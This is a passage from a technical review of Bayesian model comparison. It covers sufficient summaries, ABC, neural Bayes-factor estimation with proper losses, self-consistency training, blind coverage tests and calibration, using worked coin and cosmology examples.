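One of their examples compares two models for counts, the Poisson distribution and the more variable geometric distribution. The sum of the counts is a sufficient statistic for each model. The counts 2, 2, 2, 2 and 8, 0, 0, 0 both sum to 8, and with the example's priors, the sum alone gives K = 1.3 in favor of the Poisson model. The full data give K = 8.3 for 2, 2, 2, 2 and K = 0.003 for 8, 0, 0, 0.

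Collecting more counts does not help if we keep only their sum. Robert and colleagues prove that K then approaches a finite limit above zero that depends only on the mean count. For a mean of θ, the integrals give (1 + θ)²e^(−θ). (Their published formula has an extra division by θ, which does not affect the conclusion.) At a mean of 2 the limit is 1.22, so the Poisson model's probability approaches 0.55 whichever model produced the counts. If we keep the full data, 100 counts from the Poisson model typically give a ln K of about 20.

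They also tested ABC on simulated genetic data from three populations, using a slower likelihood-based method as the reference. In the first experiment, both methods had to infer which of two populations the third had split from. With 24 summary statistics the two methods almost always chose the same history, but with 15 they disagreed in 12% of data sets. In a harder problem with 24 statistics, they disagreed in 26%, and the correlation between the two methods' probabilities was 0.643. These data sets were deliberately small. With ten times as many genetic markers and more individuals, ABC chose the correct history every time. The authors advised treating ABC model choice as exploratory.

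Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, then showed that, roughly, K computed from a summary picks the right model given enough data if the wrong model cannot reproduce the summary's long-run average with any parameter values. They compared a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, both with a variance of 1. The sample mean, median and variance together could not separate them even with 1,000 observations. The median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, separated them almost perfectly because its long-run value differs between the two. *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) adds that when the condition fails, K favors the model with the smaller effective number of parameters, whatever the data.

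The coin problem avoids this difficulty. The review *Approximate Bayesian Computation* notes that a statistic sufficient for a larger model containing both candidates can be used to compare them without losing information. The fair coin is a special case of the coin of unknown bias, so the number of heads is enough to compare the two models.

Radev and colleagues give the network the raw data and let it learn its own summaries instead of using hand-made ones. At the exact minimum of a strictly proper loss, the network outputs the full-data posterior. An analyst can also use the loss to check a summary. Discarding information never lowers the smallest possible expected loss, so if a network trained on the raw data reaches a clearly lower loss on new simulations than one trained on the summary, the summary has discarded something that matters.

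### Data unlike any simulation

The expected loss does not constrain the output at data sets that never occur in training, and barely constrains it at very rare ones. Kühmichel and colleagues contrast this with conventional sampling methods, which, if they converge, return the posterior that Bayes' rule implies, even when the model fits poorly. A trained network's output can differ from that posterior and depend on its training data and architecture. This is a problem for model comparison, where at least one candidate usually fits badly.

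Kucharský and colleagues tried to repair the problem with self-consistency training, which starts from a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem:

p(x|M1) = p(θ|M1) p(x|θ, M1) / p(θ|x, M1).

The marginal likelihood equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior. It does not depend on θ, so this ratio must be the same for every θ. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten tosses, the prior density of its bias is 1, the likelihood is 10θ⁹(1 − θ) and the posterior density is 110θ⁹(1 − θ), so the ratio is 1/11 at every θ. If a network returned a flat posterior instead, the ratio would be 0.01 at θ = 0.5 and 0.39 at θ = 0.9. The self-consistency loss is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio over several values of θ. This loss needs no labels, so training can include real data.

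They added this loss to four kinds of network:

- a posterior network, which estimates p(θ|x, M) for each model and uses the known likelihood
- the same with a second network in place of the likelihood
- a network that estimates the evidence directly
- a classifier trained with cross-entropy

For the classifier, p(M)p(x|M)/p(M|x) must be the same for every model M, because it equals p(x). Computing this ratio requires an estimate of the evidence p(x|M), which comes from the third network.

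The study exists in two versions with partly different experiments. One experiment in the January 2026 version tested whether two groups of measurements had the same mean. All four methods estimated ln K fairly well on data from the simulated range. On data with the groups shifted farther apart than the models would normally produce, the classifier and the evidence network failed with or without self-consistency. The posterior networks improved with it, mostly on data close to the 32 shifted data sets used for the extra training.

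Two experiments on real data used bridge sampling as the reference. One modeled the reaction times of 17 people who judged whether strings of letters were words, and the other modeled yearly air travel from 15 European countries to the United States. Without self-consistency, the posterior networks' estimates of the log evidence were far off. With the known likelihood, self-consistency training on all 17 people or all 15 countries brought the estimates close to the reference. When the training included only 10 people or eight countries, the estimates for the others improved less. On the reaction times, replacing the known likelihood with a network removed the benefit.

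The later version reports more favourable results for classifiers. Its first experiment compares two ten-dimensional normal models with prior means of −2 and +2, for which the exact ln K is twice the sum of the ten measurements. Without self-consistency, the classifier was the most accurate of the four methods and remained somewhat accurate outside the simulated range. Adding self-consistency made it worse, because the loss pulled it towards the less accurate evidence network. The same happened with the air travel data and the reaction times.

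The two versions report different results for the reaction times. In the earlier one, the classifier did no better than chance even on simulated data, so it was dropped. In the later one, it identified the right model but could not estimate K accurately. The results on classifiers therefore seem to depend heavily on the details of training. When the likelihood is available, both versions favor posterior networks with self-consistency, but bridge sampling can also be used in that case, and the networks' advantage over it is speed. For models that exist only as simulators, the later version recommends a classifier without self-consistency, provided that one of the models is true.

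Another option is to widen the training data. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) compares two models of how people give ratings on a continuous scale. It reports more reliable comparisons after mixing simulated contaminants into the training data and combining several separately trained networks. Training on contaminated data changes the minimiser to the posterior probability for the contaminated versions of the models, so the contamination has to resemble what happens in real data.

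## How close trained networks come to the true posterior, and how to check

Jeffrey and Wandelt note that a trained network falls short of the minimiser because it can represent only some functions, it is trained on a finite number of simulations, and training may miss the best solution.

### The three gaps in the coin problem

Suppose a classifier for the coin problem must report log odds of the form a + b(k − 5)², where k is the number of heads in ten tosses and training can adjust only a and b. The exact log odds follow such a curve closely but not perfectly. By the theorem of Miller and colleagues, minimising a proper loss on the labels selects the curve whose probabilities are closest to the true posterior, as measured by that loss. Different proper losses can therefore select different curves, even with unlimited simulations.

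| Heads in ten tosses | Exact K | K from squared loss | K from cross-entropy | K from exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 2.07 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 9 | 9.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 93 | 49 | 56 | 64 |

All three fits are accurate at ordinary counts but much too low after ten heads, because reporting a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds little to the expected loss. The exponential loss, which puts the most weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, comes closest after ten heads but is the least accurate after eight.

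A finite training set causes errors even if the classifier can represent any function. For example, a classifier might count labels among 22,000 simulated sequences, half from each model. Ten heads occur about 1,000 times under M1 and about 11 times under M0. A count of 11 typically varies by about 3 from one training set to the next, so the estimate of K is uncertain by about 30 per cent. Nine heads occur about 107 times under M0, so the uncertainty is about 10 per cent. The precision therefore depends mainly on how many simulations come from the less probable model. Where K is a million, a training set of ordinary size contains no such simulations, and the network has to extrapolate from data sets with smaller K.

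The optimisation gap shows up when training runs with different random starting weights end at different functions. Jeffrey and Wandelt found that averaging the outputs of several such networks made the estimate of ln K significantly more accurate. Averaging reduces error that varies between runs, but not error that all the networks share.

Leeney and colleagues, who estimated Bayes factors for a radio experiment, kept the network from memorising a finite training set by generating new simulations at each of five million training steps. This requires a fast simulator, and theirs was fast enough because they had rewritten it to run on graphics processors.

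### A test with exact Bayes factors

Jeffrey and Wandelt's main test uses series of 100 measurements. Under M0, a series is a sum of cosine waves with random amplitudes, plus noise that grows along the series. M1 adds a straight-line trend with a random slope. Every random quantity is normally distributed, so both evidences have exact formulas.

Four six-layer networks were trained on a million simulated series with the l-POP loss (α = 2), and their outputs were averaged. Changing the sign of a whole series leaves the evidence for both models unchanged, so the training also used sign-flipped copies. The root-mean-square error in ln K was about 0.02, so K was typically off by about 2 per cent, and the estimates stayed accurate over many orders of magnitude.

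The problem is easier than its 100 measurements and 100 parameters suggest. The two models differ by a single random component, so the algebra of normal distributions gives

ln K = c0 + c1 (w·x)²,

where c0 and c1 are fixed numbers and w·x is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements. The network only had to find one weighted sum and square it. The result is good evidence that a large number of parameters is no obstacle in itself, but weak evidence about problems in which ln K is a complicated function of the data.

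In the same test, the networks' estimates of ln K were consistently more accurate than those from nested sampling, even though nested sampling used the exact likelihood. Nested sampling also made about 100 times as many likelihood evaluations as the networks had training simulations.

Jeffrey and Wandelt also tried estimating the two evidences separately, with a flow for each model. They shortened the series to 20 measurements to make this manageable. Even with a million simulations, the error in ln K was more than ten times the classifier's. Density estimation quickly gets harder as the data get longer, and the errors in the two densities combine in the ratio.

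### How much the loss matters

Jeffrey and Wandelt trained a network on the time series with each of three losses. For cross-entropy, they estimated p(M1|x) and p(M0|x) separately and divided one by the other to get K, which was systematically wrong once K was moderately large. The exponential loss reduced this error, and the l-POP loss left no visible error. They show these results in three scatter plots but don't give a numerical error for each loss.

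Cross-entropy itself may be the cause. At K = 10,000, the curvature of its conditional expected loss is 1/50 that of the exponential loss, so training corrects errors there more slowly.

Dividing by p(M0|x) may also contribute to the error. At K = 10,000, p(M0|x) is 0.0001, so overestimating it by 0.0001 halves K, and underestimating it by 0.0001 makes K infinite.

Testing the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy without the division, would show which of the two explanations is right, but Jeffrey and Wandelt list this loss without including it in the comparison. The plots are therefore a good reason not to divide two estimated probabilities, but a weaker reason to avoid cross-entropy.

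Rizvi and colleagues ran a larger comparison on an easier problem. Their two models were normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, so the exact ratio of the densities is e^(0.2x). They varied the loss and the output function, which converts the network's raw output into a probability or a ratio. For each setting they trained 100 networks on a million samples, averaged the predicted ratios and measured the mean absolute error.

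| Loss | Best output function | Error | Worst output function | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | sigmoid | 0.0081 | normal cumulative curve | 0.0113 |
| Squared | sigmoid | 0.0081 | normal cumulative curve | 0.0110 |
| Maximum likelihood classifier | exponential | 0.0083 | square | 0.0684 |
| Square root | exponential | 0.0075 | square | 0.6756 |

The four losses were almost equally accurate with the best output function, but the error of the square-root loss rose 90-fold with a poor one. The true ratio lies between 0.55 and 1.8 for x between −3 and 3, so the experiment does not test large Bayes factors.

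Rizvi and colleagues then varied the power in the polynomial loss from −2 to 2, training 20 networks at each value. The error was lowest at a power of 1.08, but they chose 1.24 because the error rises steeply near 1. They also replaced the square-root penalties with f^(−r/2) and f^(r/2), where f is the predicted ratio, and found the lowest error at r = 0.018.

The paper's text and one of its captions differ on how much this tuning helped. According to the text, the errors of the tuned losses were about a half to a quarter of the others. The caption gives 0.0046 for the tuned polynomial loss and 0.0045 for ordinary squared loss, and 0.0034 for the square-root loss both with and without tuning. By those numbers, tuning did not reduce the error. The caption may be wrong, since the same two untuned losses had errors of 0.0081 and 0.0075 in the earlier comparison. If those are the right baselines,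 tuning roughly halved the error.

Any gain from tuning r must come from easier optimisation, because for every r the penalty is the exponential loss applied to the reported ln K. Like the l-POP transform, r changes only how the raw output h, where f = e^h, maps to the reported ln K, which here is rh.

Rizvi and colleagues suggest that small values of r make the loss surface shallower, so that many settings of the weights give nearly correct ratios. Small values may not work as well for large Bayes factors, because with r = 0.018 the network would need a raw output of about 556 to report a ln K of 10.

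When the study was repeated on five pairs of two-dimensional normal distributions, all four losses did equally well on the two simplest pairs. On the other three, the maximum likelihood classifier loss was clearly the best of the untuned losses. Tuning r cut the error by a further 30 to 50 per cent in every case but one.

Their last test used simulated jets, which are sprays of particles, described by six features. The true ratio was unknown, so they fitted a flow to the output of each of two simulators and drew new data from the flows, for which the ratio can be computed. The choice of loss hardly mattered on these data. The errors were 0.4287 for the maximum likelihood classifier loss, 0.4291 for cross-entropy, 0.4294 for squared loss and 0.4309 for the tuned polynomial loss.

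Leeney and colleagues also tried several losses and preferred the exponential loss, but they give no figures for the others. So far, the evidence for the exponential and l-POP losses at large K is mainly Jeffrey and Wandelt's plots and the theory of how each loss weights errors.

### Errors against nested sampling

Most scientific models have no exact formula for the evidence, but if the likelihood is available, nested sampling can supply a reference value. Lehman and colleagues used nested sampling to test their multi-model network and its flow, which together estimate the evidence of each model. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in the log evidence for new simulations.

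| Problem | Data | Simulations per model | Error with the flow alone | Error with the multi-model network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cosmological models | 13 distance measurements | 500,000 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Three kinds of oscillator | 64 noisy positions | 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Two models of a decision | 400 reaction times | 500,000 | 4.0 and 5.5 | 1.8 and 1.7 |

The classifier improved on the flow in every problem, but its errors are much larger than 0.02. An error of 1.9 in the log evidence changes the evidence by a factor of about 7. The oscillator figures also come from only ten test simulations per model.

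These errors do not translate directly into errors in K, because an error that affects two models' outputs equally cancels in ln K, as does any error in the density of the flow. Lehman and colleagues compare ln K directly for one real data set, the galaxy distances measured by the DESI survey. The table compares four extensions of the standard cosmological model with the standard model.

| Extension of the standard model | ln K from nested sampling | ln K from the network |
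|---|---|---|
| Dark energy with a different constant pressure-to-density ratio | −2.42 | −1.94 |
| Dark energy that changes over time | −1.64 | −1.40 |
| Free neutrino mass | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Curved space | −1.89 | −1.65 |

The nested-sampling values have uncertainties of 0.22 to 0.24. The largest difference, 0.48, changes K by a factor of 1.6, too little to alter anyone's conclusion. The network's value is higher in all four rows. Every row uses the same estimate for the standard model, so one shared error may explain this.

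Lehman and colleagues also tested how accuracy depends on the number of measurements, using mixtures of three normal distributions whose density they knew exactly. They trained the single-model version of the method, in which the classifier corrects a flow, on about five million simulations. The error in the log density was 0.45 with 64 measurements, 1.3 with 128, 3.0 with 256 and 14 with 512. With 512 measurements, the flow alone had an error of 16, so the classifier corrected very little.

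Leeney and colleagues compared their network with nested sampling on 1,600 simulated observations, about half of which contained the signal. The two methods broadly agreed up to a ln K of about 10, above which the network's estimates were too low. A shortage of informative simulations seems the more likely cause, because when ln K is above 10, fewer than one data set in 22,000 comes from the model without the signal. They instead attribute the low estimates to the classifier's output saturating near one, but under the exponential loss the output is ln K itself and has no upper limit.

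They consider the shortfall irrelevant for decisions about detection. This is reasonable for their "three sigma" threshold, a ln K of about 5, which they used to compare antenna orientations. But their "five sigma" threshold, a ln K of 14.4, is well inside the range where the network underestimates ln K, so the network probably understates how often an observation would reach it.

They also found that the network classified the simulated observations better than nested sampling did. Nested sampling gave a positive ln K to a noticeable share of the observations without a signal, while the network consistently gave them negative values. They suggest that training on the full range of simulations protects the network against false alarms.

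No function of the data can have a lower expected error rate than the exact posterior probability. If the network really was better than nested sampling, either the nested-sampling values were inaccurate or the two methods used different information. Leeney and colleagues mention that training converged much faster when they also gave the network the nuisance parameters, which describe the foreground and the instrument rather than the signal. If the tested network received these values, it estimated a different Bayes factor, one that treats them as known.

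### The blind coverage test

For a model that exists only as a simulator, there is no reference value of K. Jeffrey and Wandelt's blind coverage test needs only labelled simulations that the network has not trained on:

1. Convert each output into a posterior probability for M1.
2. Sort the data sets into narrow bins by that probability.
3. In each bin, compare the fraction of data sets that really came from M1 with the predicted probability.

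For example, take 400 data sets to which the network gives a probability close to 0.9. If the network is right, about 360 of them come from M1. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the fraction is

√(P(1 − P)/n),

where P is the predicted probability and n is the number of data sets in the bin. Here the standard error is 0.015. A fraction of 0.89 would be unremarkable, while a fraction of 0.84 would be four standard errors too low and would show that the network is overconfident. Dividing each bin's discrepancy by its standard error should give values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about one.

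Jeffrey and Wandelt first checked the test on the time series, where they knew the exact K, and found that the scatter matched the binomial prediction. They then applied it to real data from the Dark Energy Survey, which measures how the gravity of matter distorts the images of distant galaxies. Neighbouring galaxies may also line up for other reasons, which can mimic the distortion. M1 includes this alignment with an unknown strength, and M0 leaves it out.

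Jeffrey and Wandelt trained 13 networks on 20,000 simulations from each model, and the coverage test showed only the expected scatter. For the real data, the base-10 logarithm of K was −0.8 ± 0.3, or odds of about 6 to 1 against alignment. They call this a demonstration because they simplified the sources of systematic error. The uncertainty of 0.3 comes from the spread among the 13 networks, so it excludes any error they all share.

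With 40,000 simulations, some of the networks overfitted at the recommended l-POP setting of α = 2, so Jeffrey and Wandelt used α = 1. The transform is then J(h) = 2h, which makes the loss the plain exponential loss with the raw output doubled.

They advise against using held-out loss to choose α, because changing α changes how to interpret the loss. That seems too cautious. The penalty is the same function of the reported ln K for every α, so the held-out losses are comparable.

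Lehman and colleagues applied the coverage test to two problems without a usable likelihood. One used 13 summary statistics to compare four models of a nerve cell, and the other used 362 to compare two models of how galaxies trace dark matter. The observed fractions agreed with the predicted probabilities in both problems.

### What the coverage test misses

The coverage test compares each output with the share of M1 among the data sets that receive it. It does not check whether those data sets have different true posteriors, which the network should have distinguished. The classifier from the earlier coin comparison that always outputs 0.5 therefore passes, although Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, rightly call such a classifier useless.

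Less obvious failures also pass the coverage test. Suppose a classifier for the coin problem uses only whether the number of heads is extreme (two or fewer, or eight or more). It returns 0.83 for extreme counts and 0.34 for the rest, which are the correct fractions for those two groups, so it passes the test exactly. Yet it returns 0.83 for both eight heads and ten heads, where the exact probabilities are 0.67 and 0.989. Similarly, the tests on the nerve-cell and galaxy models cannot show whether the summary statistics left out information that would distinguish the models.

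A strictly proper score on held-out simulations does detect this. The two-valued classifier has an average Brier penalty of 0.196, compared with 0.187 for the exact posterior. Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging posterior probabilities by such a score and using calibration measures only during development, to decide whether the outputs need correcting. They add that a somewhat miscalibrated classifier can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that distinguishes the classes poorly.

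The smallest possible score is usually unknown, and without the exact posterior nobody could tell whether 0.196 is close to it. Two networks are easier to compare, because the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their average regrets, whatever the true posterior is. The two checks work best together, since the coverage test shows whether the stated probabilities match the frequencies, and the score shows which of several networks gets the most information out of the data.

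Neither check tests very large Bayes factors well. If ln K is 10, K is about 22,000, and with equal priors about one data set in 22,000 with this K comes from M0. A held-out sample of 1,000 such data sets would contain on average about 0.05 from M0. If none comes from M0, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that the average probability of M0 is below about 0.003, which corresponds to a K above about 330. A network could therefore pass both checks whether it gave a K of 22,000 or 22 million.

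Measuring K to within about 30 per cent would take about 220,000 held-out data sets with this value of K, because ten of them need to come from M0. A proper score has the same problem, because it uses the same labels and nearly all of them are identical.

The bins can also hide errors. A top bin covering probabilities from 0.95 to 1 mixes data sets with a K of 19 and others with a K of a million, and the smaller values determine the result. Binning by ln K instead would show how large K can get before the labels can no longer test the network. Beyond that point, the analyst needs an independent calculation. Leeney and colleagues recommend checking a few important cases with nested sampling, which is possible only if the likelihood is available.

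### When a proper loss produces calibrated outputs

The exact posterior is calibrated, but a trained network does not output it exactly, so training with a proper loss does not by itself guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that training need not reach the global minimum for the network to be calibrated. It is enough that adjusting the outputs afterwards with a function that does not change too abruptly cannot reduce the loss much.

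The argument is short for squared loss. Let η be an adjustment that depends only on the output f, has a size of at most 1 and changes no faster than f does. The smooth calibration error c is the largest value that the average of η(f)(m − f) can take for any such η, where m is the label. For a calibrated classifier c is zero, because m − f averages to zero at every output. Replacing f by f + tη(f), where t is a positive number, changes the average squared loss by

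−2t × (average of η(f)(m − f)) + t² × (average of η(f)²).

For the η that gives the largest average, the change in squared loss is at most −2tc + t², and choosing t = c makes this bound −c². So whenever the smooth calibration error is c, some adjustment lowers the squared loss by at least c². If no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, then c is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues also prove the converse, that such adjustments can lower the loss only slightly when the classifier is nearly calibrated.

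They consider the condition plausible for well-trained deep networks, since if a simple adjustment of a network's output would lower the loss, the network could usually learn that adjustment itself. However, the condition concerns the expected loss, while training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples. A network that has memorised its training set may be badly calibrated on new data even if no such adjustment would lower its training loss.

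*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives calibration guarantees for training with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. It also covers adjustments to the raw output before the sigmoid, the natural kind for cross-entropy. These guarantees concern only calibration. When the labels are balanced, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 also satisfies them, because no adjustment based only on a constant output can improve it.

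The best-known example of miscalibration comes from image classifiers. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues (2017) found that as networks became more accurate, their probabilities became less well calibrated. They traced this to greater capacity and to changes in normalisation and regularisation, but could not explain why these had that effect. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy they tried and often the most effective.

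*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) confirmed that much of the miscalibration is overconfidence or underconfidence, which a single number, the temperature, can correct. After this correction, the calibration error still grew for every model as the test images became less like the training images. Before the correction, the best-calibrated models were trained with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values. Even so, the study recommends training without label smoothing and correcting the temperature afterwards. Another reason to avoid label smoothing in model comparison is that it shifts the optimal output away from the posterior probability.

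An analyst with a simulator can generate fresh labelled data to fit this correction. For a comparison of two models with equal priors, temperature scaling divides every reported ln K by the same temperature. A temperature of 1.2 lowers ln K from 6 to 5. The fitted temperature depends mostly on data sets with moderate K, where both labels occur often enough to matter. Applying it at ln K = 15 assumes that the network exaggerates by the same proportion there, which simulations can rarely test.
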